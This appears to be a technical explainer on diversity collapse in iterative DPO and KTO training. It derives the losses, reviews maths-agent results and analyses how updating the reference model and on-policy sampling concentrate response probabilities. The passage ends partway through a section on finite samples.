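# Diversity Collapse in Iterative Preference Optimisation with DPO and KTO

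## How iterative preference optimisation works

Iterative preference optimisation trains a language model in rounds. In each round, the model generates several responses to each of a large set of prompts, a labeller (a program, a second model or a person) marks the responses as better or worse, and a training step makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less probable. The next round starts from the resulting model. A better response in chat is one that people would prefer, while in mathematics it is usually one with the right final answer. Developers apply the method late in training, once the model can follow instructions.

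The training step minimises a loss function, which Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) computes from pairs of responses, one better and one worse, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) computes from single responses marked good or bad. Both methods rely on contrast between responses, which can shrink because responses to the same prompt tend to become more alike over successive rounds. A large fall in the variety of these responses is called diversity collapse.

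### One round

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, because it defines a probability distribution over responses for every prompt. A policy with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y|x)$. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so this probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the response.

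Developers produce the first policy by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains an existing model to imitate worked examples. The preference optimisation loss measures how far the policy has moved from a frozen reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the first round, the reference model is normally a copy of the fine-tuned model. In later rounds, developers either keep that copy or replace it with the policy from the end of the previous round.

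The policy then generates $N$ responses to every prompt, sampling each token from its predicted probabilities. A sampling temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, a higher temperature flattens them so that unlikely tokens appear more often, and a lower temperature sharpens them. Sampling all the responses from the current policy is called on-policy sampling, and sampling them from more than one model, such as the current policy and the previous round's, is called mixture sampling.

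The labelling method depends on the task. For a maths problem, a program can compare the final answer with the known one, which is cheap but misses faulty reasoning that ends at the right number. Open-ended requests have no answer key, and human raters are expensive. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a model on public datasets of human comparisons and used it in place of human raters. A model used this way is called a reward model if it gives each response a score.

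DPO needs one correct and one incorrect response to the same prompt, so a prompt contributes nothing if all $N$ responses are correct or all are incorrect. KTO can use any labelled response by itself. Training on these data completes the round, and the new policy generates the responses for the next one.

Entropy and pass@$k$ help track diversity. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability over responses or tokens, and it is zero when one option has all the probability. Pass@$k$ is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and a policy that gives the same answer in all $k$ attempts scores no higher on pass@$k$ than on pass@1.

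### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from an objective that earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) already used. It asks for a policy that earns a high reward $r(x,y)$ while staying near the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

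Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the policy's own responses. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For a given prompt it equals $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that are improbable under the reference model. A larger KL coefficient $\beta$ pulls the policy more strongly towards the reference model.

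For any fixed reward this objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by an exponential of the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it sums over every possible response, but Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it. Solving the equation for the reward gives a sum of two terms: $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio $\pi^*(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, and $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the same for every response to the prompt. They then assumed the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that response $y_w$ beats response $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between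 the two rewards counts, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)\big],\qquad \hat r_w=\beta\log\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)},\qquad \hat r_l=\beta\log\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs, $y_w$ is the winning response, $y_l$ is the losing one, and $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are their implicit rewards. An implicit reward is positive if training has made the response more probable than under the reference model, and negative if less probable. The loss does not use a separate reward model, although one may have supplied the labels.

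At the start of training, the policy and reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser, the gap between the implicit rewards grows to about 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63, still close to its starting value. Each pair's gradient is weighted by $\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$, which starts at one half. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this weight falls to one tenth only when the log-ratios of winner and loser differ by about 22, compared with 4.4 when $\beta$ is 0.5. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model because a smaller change in the log-ratios is enough to reduce the loss by the same amount.

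But DPO contains no KL term that acts at every step. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out that the constraint holds only at the optimal solution, and they give this as a reason DPO overfits more easily than methods with an explicit penalty.

### The KTO loss

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, did away with the pairs. They borrowed from the prospect theory of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, according to which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point, and feel losses more keenly. Their loss is

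$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

where $r_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ and $z_0=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y'|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)\big)$.

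The function $v$ gives the value of a response. $\mathcal{D}$ now holds single responses with their labels, and $r_\theta$ is still an implicit reward, but $\beta$ is now outside it. Because $y'$ ranges over every response the policy might write, the baseline $z_0$ measures how far the policy as a whole has drifted from the reference model. A desirable response gains value only to the extent that its log-ratio rises above this baseline, so crude changes that raise the divergence along with the reward do not increase its value.

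Computing $z_0$ exactly would require fresh samples at every step. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead take the $m$ examples in a small batch, match each prompt with the response to the next prompt, and average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, replacing a negative result with zero:

$$\hat z_0=\max\Big(0,\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_\theta(x_i,y_j)\Big),\qquad j=(i \bmod m)+1$$

Training treats the baseline estimate as a constant. The KTO paper acknowledges that the estimate is biased, but removing the baseline lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths problems, by 4.0 points.

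The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable examples count, and both default to 1. The term $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two applies to $y$, and it only keeps the loss from going negative. For data with $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that $\lambda_D n_D/(\lambda_U n_U)$ lies between 1 and 1.5. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, that means leaving $\lambda_U$ at 1 and setting $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15.

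The two losses also treat difficult examples differently. DPO gives most weight to the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly. KTO's gradient shrinks when the policy gives a response a much higher or much lower probability than the reference model does, so a desirable response with a much lower probability hardly changes the policy. This protects against wrong labels, but it can also mean that the policy never learns from a rare but correct solution.

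### Three rounds of mathematics with a code interpreter

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, ran this loop on maths problems and varied many of its settings. Their main model was Gemma-1.1-it-7B, an open model from Google. It solved problems by reasoning in words, writing Python code, reading the code interpreter's output and continuing, for at most six turns. The whole exchange, called a trajectory, serves as the response $y$. Before the first round, they fine-tuned the model with three passes over about 510,000 solutions written by another model.

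For the rounds, they assembled 60,000 prompts by rephrasing or otherwise altering the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, a harder collection that runs from algebra to calculus. They split the prompts at random into three disjoint sets, one for each round, so the policy never trained on the same prompt in two rounds. For each prompt, they sampled 30 trajectories at temperature 1.0, 20 from the current policy and 10 from the previous round's policy. The first round had no predecessor, so they used the model after three passes of fine-tuning as the current policy and the model after one pass as the previous one.

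Xiong and colleagues sorted the trajectories into winners and losers by checking the final answer. The model sometimes produced a memorised answer after its code failed, so they discarded winners in which the interpreter had just reported a bug. They then drew one winner and one loser at random for each prompt, using them as a pair for DPO or as two separate examples for KTO. This gave 15,000 to 20,000 training examples a round. To find a right and a wrong attempt at the same problem, they generated about 600,000 trajectories, 30 for each of about 20,000 prompts, and trained on only a small fraction of them.

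Training made at most one pass through the examples, in batches of 32. The best DPO run used $\beta = 0.1$ (the paper writes $\beta$ as $\eta$). The best checkpoint, chosen by its score on 1,000 held-out prompts, usually appeared after 150 to 600 steps. It then became both the starting policy and the reference model for the next round.

The multi-turn losses M-DPO and M-KTO sum the log-ratios over the turns the model wrote and exclude the interpreter's messages, so the policy does not learn to predict program output. Because the code determines what the interpreter returns, the single-turn derivation also applies to multiple turns without a correction term.

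On GSM8K, three rounds of DPO raised accuracy from 77.5% to 83.9%, and KTO reached 82.1%. On MATH, DPO raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 46.1% to 51.2%, and KTO raised it to 49.5%. Most of DPO's gain on GSM8K came in the first round, which added 4.0 of the 6.4 points and brought accuracy to 81.5%. After the second round it was 82.5%. Xiong and colleagues repeated the comparison on three other models. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on GSM8K and then on MATH, in per cent.

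| Starting model | After fine-tuning | Imitating correct responses only | Iterative DPO | Iterative KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-it-7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 79.2 / 47.3 | 83.9 / 51.2 | 82.1 / 49.5 |
| CodeGemma-1.1-it-7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 78.8 / 48.4 | 81.5 / 50.1 | 81.6 / 49.6 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 43.7 | 82.3 / 47.5 | 81.7 / 46.7 |
| Gemma-2-it-9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 84.2 / 52.6 | 86.3 / 54.5 | 86.1 / 54.5 |

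The third column matters most for diversity. It shows a method that samples responses in the same way but fine-tunes only on the correct ones. This method improved far less than DPO and KTO, which suggests that much of their benefit comes from the incorrect responses. The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of DPO and KTO, because the initial fine-tuning was also a form of imitation and may have already produced most of the gains that imitation could give.

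The evidence for a difference between DPO and KTO is weak. The GSM8K test has 1,319 problems, so an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and most of the gaps in the table are smaller than that. Ethayarajh and colleagues found KTO 13.5 points ahead of DPO on GSM8K, but that was after a single pass over a fixed set of chat preferences, and KTO has no comparable lead here. All these figures come from small 2024 models and serve to compare training methods, not to show what language models can do.

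### Origins and present use

DPO began as an offline method, in which developers collected preference pairs once, often from other models, and trained on them. During training, the policy moves away from this data. Dong and colleagues cite measurements from Anthropic's early work on Claude in which responses were, on average, more than $e^{25}$ (about 70 billion) times as probable under the trained policy as under the starting model. Comparisons between old responses provide little information about a policy that has changed this much. Anthropic and Meta had both reported gains from collecting new feedback on the current model throughout training, using PPO, an older and more demanding reinforcement learning algorithm. From 2023, several groups did the same with DPO.

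KTO was soon applied iteratively too. In *Orca-Math* (February 2024), Mitra, Khanpour and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B on 200,000 synthetic word problems, then sampled four responses to each and labelled them by final answer. GSM8K accuracy rose from 79.91% after fine-tuning to 85.06% after one round of KTO and 86.87% after a second. Incorrect responses were already scarce, with all four responses correct for about 80,000 problems in the first round and 104,000 in the second. For these problems, the team used wrong answers borrowed from other problems. Dropping those problems instead lowered accuracy by 1.4 points over two rounds of KTO, and from 84.23% to 60.73% in one round of DPO. The paper does not explain the DPO result.

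Online reinforcement learning has since become the usual choice for reasoning tasks. It generates new responses throughout training and scores them with an automatic check. *PaperGym* (2026) calls this the dominant approach to training models for reasoning after pretraining. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to a prompt and rewards each according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes a model whose final training stage uses a variant of GRPO.

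Preference losses remain in use alongside GRPO. *MR-Align* (2025) applies KTO to the factual accuracy of reasoning models. In *Aletheia* (2026), which trains models to judge computer code, DPO on responses collected in advance rivals online GRPO at the larger model sizes. Neither paper tests training in rounds. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta come much closer in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied only how often the model that generates the responses received the latest weights. On Math500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the untrained model scored 47.4% and offline DPO scored 53.7%. Refreshing the generator every 100 steps raised the score to 58.9%. Fully online DPO and GRPO, which refresh it at every step, both scored between 58% and 59%. These results suggest that most of the benefit comes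 from generating new responses periodically, and that DPO in short rounds performs as well as GRPO, or nearly so.

Online training also needs contrast between responses. In Lanchantin and colleagues' maths runs, roughly half the prompts in each batch produced only right or only wrong responses. DPO had to skip these prompts, and such prompts give GRPO no training signal either, because every response's reward equals the group average.

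## What updating the reference model does to response probabilities

When each round of training uses the previous round's policy as its reference model, the policy can end up much further from its starting point than if every round kept the original reference. Simple algebra gives the distance if every round reaches the exact optimum of its objective. Real runs stop short of that optimum and learn from limited samples, but the ideal case shows which changes come from the objective itself.

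### How rounds compound

Take the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective and let the reward stay the same in every round. In round $t$ the reference model is $\pi_{t-1}$, the policy from the end of the round before, so

$$\pi_t(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{t-1}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. The policy $\pi_{t-1}$ came from $\pi_{t-2}$ in the same way. Working back to the starting policy $\pi_0$ gives, after $T$ rounds,

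$$\pi_T(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(T\,r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

So $T$ rounds with an updated reference give the same policy as a single round with the KL coefficient cut to $\beta/T$. If the reference stays at $\pi_0$, the optimum is $\pi_0\exp(r/\beta)$ in every round, so further rounds don't change a policy that has reached it.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025; *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*) give the same result for rewards that differ between rounds, with the sum of the rewards replacing $T\,r$. They trained visual question-answering models on easy, then medium, then hard preference pairs, and reset the reference after each stage. They consider the compounding an advantage because each reset returns the KL penalty to zero, so a distant reference no longer holds the policy back. Resetting the reference also means that no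 term in the objective limits the policy's total distance from $\pi_0$.

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D, with starting probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. A and B are right and score 1, C and D are wrong and score 0, and $\beta$ is 1. Each round multiplies the probabilities of A and B by $e$, about 2.72, and then rescales all four so they sum to 1.

| Rounds completed | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) | Total right |
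|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.494 | 0.370 | 0.091 | 0.045 | 0.864 |
| 2 | 0.540 | 0.405 | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.945 |
| 3 | 0.559 | 0.420 | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.979 |

With a fixed reference, the policy would stay at the values for one round. Updating the reference nearly eliminates the wrong responses but leaves the ratio of A to B at 4 to 3, however long training continues. Entropy, measured with natural logarithms, falls from 1.28 to 0.78 over the three rounds, entirely because the wrong responses lose probability. It cannot fall below 0.68, its value when A and B share all the probability.

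That loss makes wrong responses too rare to pair reliably with right ones. At the start, 30 samples almost certainly include a wrong response. After three rounds, they include one only about 47% of the time, so about half of such prompts would give DPO no usable pair, even though the policy still gives both right answers as readily as before.

Pass@$k$ cannot fall in this ideal case, because the probability of every correct response rises by the same factor. If pass@$k$ falls on the training prompts in a real run with right-or-wrong scores, the cause must be the finite samples and gradient steps that the ideal case leaves out.

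Updating the reference amplifies small differences in score. Suppose a reward model gives A a score of 1.0 and B a score of 0.9, with C and D still at 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. One round multiplies the ratio of A to B by $\exp(0.1/0.1)$, raising it from 1.33 to 3.6. The ratio stays there if the reference is fixed, but if the reference is updated each round, it rises to 9.9 after the second round and 26.8 after the third, when A has about 96% of the probability. The reward model may have scored A higher because of its length or phrasing, or by chance. If that error repeats in every round, it compounds just as a real difference in quality would.

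The formula applies to a prompt that the policy trains on in every round. Xiong and colleagues never reused a prompt, so most of the change in their policy's responses to any one problem had to come from training on other problems. How far the probabilities compound in such a run depends on how well training on some problems carries over to others.

### Whether the objective favours one answer

Several recent papers argue that narrow output is built into this kind of training. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, make the case from the optimum itself. For one run with a fixed reference, they compare any two responses with the formula

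$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

When the rewards differ, the second term can be much larger than the first. At $\beta=0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two equally likely responses about $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other. A single run at this setting produces the same ratio as 100 rounds with an updated reference at $\beta=0.1$.

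When the rewards are equal, the second term is zero and the two responses keep their original ratio at any $\beta$. If the starting model makes a textbook solution 1,000 times as likely as an unusual one, so does the optimum, and more rounds will not correct the imbalance. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, since they call a policy diverse only if all its high-reward responses have high probability. Their argument is therefore consistent with the four-response example.

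A less likely response can overtake a more likely one if its reward is higher. In one of their examples, a common response has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and a rarer one has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The optimum favours the common response when $\beta$ is above about 0.132 and the rarer one when it is below. If the reference model is updated after each round, adding rounds has the same effect as lowering $\beta$, so the equivalent $\beta$ can cross this threshold while the actual $\beta$ stays fixed. At $\beta=0.5$, three rounds are equivalent to one round at 0.167, which still favours the common response. A fourth round lowers the equivalent value to 0.125, which favours the rarer one.

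*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead traces the problem to the reverse KL divergence between the policy and a target distribution, which standard policy-gradient training amounts to minimising. Reverse KL has a reputation for settling on one peak of a target that has several, and the paper concludes that a policy trained with GRPO will collapse onto one kind of high-reward response even with a KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues accept the link to reverse KL but reject the conclusion. They point out that a single bell curve fitted to two peaks can only settle on one of them, whereas a model flexible enough to represent both can match the target. Their argument is stronger where the optimum is concerned, since a language model is very flexible, but a run that stops early may still settle on one peak.

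*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward pushes the model towards a few outcomes, and that the KL term only counteracts this. Updating the reference model resets the KL term to zero at the start of every round, so it no longer counteracts the shift from earlier rounds.

A guarantee that every response keeps some probability offers little protection against collapse, because a response with a probability of $10^{-40}$ will practically never appear in a sample. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves such a guarantee for the KL-regularised optimum, provided the reference model gives every response some probability, and infers that the policy cannot collapse. The proof still holds after any number of rounds with an updated reference, because multiplying a positive number by an exponential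 never makes it zero. But *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) uses the same kind of optimum to show that almost all the probability goes to the best option once its reward advantage is large relative to $\beta$.

That paper applies the formula to whole solution strategies instead of single responses. This matters for mathematics, where an answer check scores every correct response equally, but one strategy may succeed every time and another nine times in ten. If a strategy's score is its success rate, these two score 1.0 and 0.9. The gap then compounds as it did for A and B, provided training changes how often the policy chooses each strategy but not how often the strategy succeeds.

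### When the DPO loss has no finite optimum

The ideal update assumes that each round's loss has a finite optimum. For DPO, whether it does depends on how consistently the better response wins. If a response wins a fraction $q$ of its comparisons with another, the loss is lowest when their implicit rewards differ by $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. For $q=0.9$ this is about 2.2. At $\beta=0.1$ the log-ratios of the two responses must then differ by about 22, which multiplies the odds of the winner against the loser by about 3.5 billion. The difference grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1, so when the right response always beats the wrong one, the loss has no finite optimum and keeps falling as the wrong response becomes less probable.

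Mathematics with checked answers is such a case. Xiong and colleagues assume the Bradley-Terry model and define the reward as 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under that model, a right trajectory would beat a wrong one in only 73% of comparisons, but in their data the right one always wins. The learning rate and stopping time therefore determine how far the policy moves, rather than the reward of 1 in the formula, so the choice of checkpoint is part of the regularisation.

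The compounding formula still applies if the reward is replaced by the distance the policy moves before a round stops. Suppose a round ends when the log-ratios of winners and losers differ by 2. At $\beta=0.1$ the implicit rewards then differ by 0.2, and the policy has moved as far as an ideal update would move it if the actual rewards differed by that amount. Three such rounds, with the reference updated between them, multiply the odds of a right response against a wrong one by $e^6$, or about 400.

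Here a fixed reference only weakens the gradient, whereas in the ideal case it sets a ceiling. Resetting the reference returns every pair's gradient weight to 0.5. With a fixed reference, a pair like the ones above would start the second round with a weight of 0.45 at $\beta=0.1$, or 0.27 at $\beta=0.5$. The choice between a fixed and an updated reference should therefore matter more when $\beta$ is large, at least for small movements like this one.

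KTO is derived differently from DPO, so the compounding formula does not apply to it exactly, but resetting the reference has a similar effect. If KTO's baseline is held constant, the value of an undesirable response keeps rising as its probability falls, so training on consistent labels again has no finite stopping point. A reset also returns every response to the point where KTO's gradient is largest.

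### Partial updates and mixed samples

Developers can also update the reference only part of the way, or add responses from other models to the training data. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analysed both choices over many rounds. They worked mainly with Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO meant to reduce overfitting. IPO maximises the probability that the policy's response beats one drawn from a sampling distribution $\mu$, minus the usual KL penalty. Its optimum has a closed form:

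$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(w_\mu(y)/\beta\big),\qquad w_\mu(y)=\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,P(y\succ y')$$

Here $P(y\succ y')$ is the probability that $y$ beats $y'$, so $w_\mu(y)$ is the average win rate of $y$ against sampled opponents. Chen and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse of the KL coefficient, but here $\beta$ is the coefficient itself. The win rate replaces the reward, and because it never exceeds 1, the optimum is finite even when correct responses always beat incorrect ones.

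Their model has two further settings. The reference mixing $\alpha$ sets how closely the reference follows the current policy, and the on-policy share $\lambda$ sets how much of the sampling distribution comes from it:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)}\propto\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_0^{1-\alpha},\qquad \mu_t=\lambda\,\pi_t+(1-\lambda)\,\nu$$

The distribution $\nu$ is a static source such as a frozen earlier model. A fixed reference has $\alpha=0$, a fully updated one has $\alpha=1$, and purely on-policy sampling has $\lambda=1$. Putting both mixtures into the closed form gives the policy for the next round:

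$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_0(y)^{1-\alpha}\,\exp\!\big(w_{\mu_t}(y)/\beta\big)$$

To see the effect of $\alpha$, take two responses whose win rates differ by a constant $g$, and let $\rho_t$ be the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Each round turns $\rho_t$ into $\alpha\rho_t+(1-\alpha)\rho_0+g/\beta$. For $\alpha$ below 1 this settles at

$$\rho_\infty=\rho_0+\frac{g}{\beta(1-\alpha)}$$

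Comparing this with the compounding formula shows that partial updating is equivalent to $1/(1-\alpha)$ rounds of full updating, which is two rounds for $\alpha=0.5$ and ten for $\alpha=0.9$. At $\alpha=1$ there is no limit.

The main collapse theorem assumes that preferences rank all the responses, so that each response does at least as well against every opponent as the one ranked below it, and strictly better against at least one. At $\alpha=1$, Chen and colleagues prove that from some round onward entropy falls in every round, and that the probability of the top response tends to 1. The detailed proof requires some static data, with $\lambda$ below 1.

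This result depends on the assumption that no two responses tie. In the four-response example, the right responses A and B always beat the wrong responses C and D, and tie with each other. A and B therefore have equal win rates, exactly 0.5 higher than those of C and D, whatever the sampling distribution. IPO with $\alpha=1$ removes C and D and leaves the probabilities of A and B in a ratio of 4 to 3. The theorem predicts a single surviving response when preferences are graded, as in chat, but not when an answer check treats all right responses alike.

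For $\alpha$ below 1, an exact collapse is impossible, but the policy can come close. Chen and colleagues identify $\lambda/(\beta(1-\alpha))$ as the quantity that governs concentration, and prove that after enough rounds the top response has a probability of at least

$$1-\frac{1}{\exp\!\Big(\dfrac{\lambda\,\delta}{2\beta(1-\alpha)}\Big)-1}$$

where $\delta$ is $(1-\lambda)$ times the smallest difference in win rate, against the static source, between neighbours in the ranking. This bound is loose. Suppose neighbours differ by 0.1 in win rate against every opponent, with $\lambda=0.5$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.9$. The bound guarantees the top response 60% of the probability, while the limit above, starting from equal probabilities, gives it more than 99.99%. When the exponent is below about 0.69 the bound is negative and carries no information. The same is true at $\lambda=1$, where $\delta$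 is zero, so it does not cover purely on-policy training at all. The bound also omits any preference that $\pi_0$ already has for lower-ranked responses.

The role of $\lambda$ is less certain than that of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Because $\delta$ contains $1-\lambda$, the exponent is proportional to $\lambda(1-\lambda)$ and shrinks as the on-policy share of samples rises above half. The leading factor $\lambda$ comes from a step in the proof that multiplies the whole difference in win rates by $\lambda$, although the update rule does not.

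Their analysis of a single round gives better evidence. If one good response beats another 73% of the time, and both nearly always beat a large number of poor responses, comparisons with the poor responses hardly distinguish the two good ones. When only 10% of the samples are good, one IPO round at $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the ratio of the better response's probability to the other's by about 1.3. When 90% are good, it multiplies the ratio by about 8. As the policy improves, on-policy sampling produces a larger share of good responses, so each round separates the best responses more sharply than the last. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for preferences with a few strong responses and a long tail of weak ones.

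They also claim that neither a more diverse reference model nor a diverse static source of samples can prevent concentration in the long run, because repeated rounds dilute the influence of anything static. At $\alpha=1$ the conclusion follows for ranked preferences, but dilution is only part of the reason. The static source keeps its share of the samples in every round, and it fails to help because a higher-ranked response has the higher win rate against any mixture of opponents. For $\alpha$ below 1 the claim is too strong. The term $\rho_0$ appears undiminished in the limit above, so a more even $\pi_0$ still makes the final policy more even, although the influence of the policy's own starting point does fade. The analysis also treats every preference probability as known exactly, so it cannot show whether a second model would help by supplying wrong answers that the current policy no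 longer produces.

### Cyclic preferences

Preferences need not form a ranking at all. People may prefer one response for its accuracy, a second for its clarity and a third for its brevity, so that each beats one of the others and loses to the remaining one. In such a cycle, the more often the policy gives one response, the higher the win rate of whichever response beats it, and the favourite keeps changing. For three responses that each beat the next with probability $\tfrac12+a$, Chen and colleagues show that the even mixture is unstable and the policy oscillates around it if

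$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2}>1$$

A fully updated reference meets the condition for oscillation whenever any samples are on-policy. With a fixed reference, on-policy sampling and $a=0.2$, oscillation requires $\beta$ below about 0.12. Oscillation does not occur in mathematics tasks with checked answers, because scoring answers as right or wrong cannot produce a cycle.

The paper also gives a condition that guarantees convergence to a single stable policy for any preferences:

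$$\alpha+\frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\big\|P-\tfrac12\big\|_2<1$$

The norm measures how far the matrix of preference probabilities is from one in which every probability is 1/2, and for $K$ responses it is at most $(K-1)/2$. With four responses, a fixed reference and half the samples on-policy, any $\beta$ above 0.375 always satisfies the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for convergence, so a run at $\beta=0.1$ may still converge. With $\alpha=1$, the condition can never hold.

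### The DPO versions and the simulations

An appendix shows that some of the results hold with small changes for DPO, which has no closed-form solution for general preferences. DPO oscillates under the same three-way cycle and, when the reference is fixed, does so at values of $\beta$ up to four times as large as for IPO. With a fully updated reference, it also collapses onto the top response, but the proof requires each response to do strictly better than the next one against every opponent, while the IPO proof requires this against only one.

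Other results are much weaker. The DPO convergence guarantee assumes that the optimal implicit rewards stay bounded, which excludes the case where right always beats wrong. Even where the guarantee applies, its condition is too strict to be useful in practice. With four responses, a uniform static source, a fixed reference and half the samples on-policy, it requires $\beta$ to be above 128. The DPO concentration bound depends on $\lambda$ only through the factor $1-\lambda$, so it provides no evidence that on-policy sampling increases concentration. When preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the paper proves that the DPO optimum does not depend on the sampling distribution. The example of the two good responses used such preferences, so the sharpening there is specific to IPO.

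Chen and colleagues tested the IPO theory on preferences derived from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts, picked one of the five qualities at random for every pair, and converted the difference in ratings into a preference probability. This produced 4,924 sets of preferences with a consistent ranking and 118 with cycles. They excluded the remaining third of the sets, which fitted neither definition.

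The update rule was applied 3,000 times to each set of preferences, starting from equal response probabilities. Raising either $\alpha$ or $\lambda/\beta$ drove entropy close to zero with ranked preferences and made the oscillations larger on average with cyclic ones. In one cyclic example, the policy oscillated at $\alpha=0.9$ with $\beta=1.25$, and at $\alpha=0.45$ with a much lower $\beta$ of 0.0625. This suggests that a reference close to the current policy can cause instability even when the pull towards it is strong.

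The simulations support the predictions about $\alpha$ and $\beta$ but barely test the one about $\lambda$. The averaged results vary only $\beta$ and keep $\lambda$ at 0.5, so they cannot separate the effects of on-policy sampling and a weaker KL penalty. The cycles may be partly artificial, since they arise from choosing a different quality for each pair and not from people's own comparisons. Most importantly, each simulation updates four probabilities by formula, without training a language model. A real policy spreads probability over an enormous number of responses, and every gradient step changes the probabilities of many of them, including responses that never appeared in the training data.

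## What finite samples and gradient steps add

In the ideal update, correct responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities through any number of rounds. Real training uses a few dozen samples per prompt and a few hundred gradient steps, so one correct response can displace another with the same reward.

### Correct responses that go unsampled

If the policy uses a correct method with probability $p$, the chance that $N$ independent samples all miss it is $(1-p)^N$.

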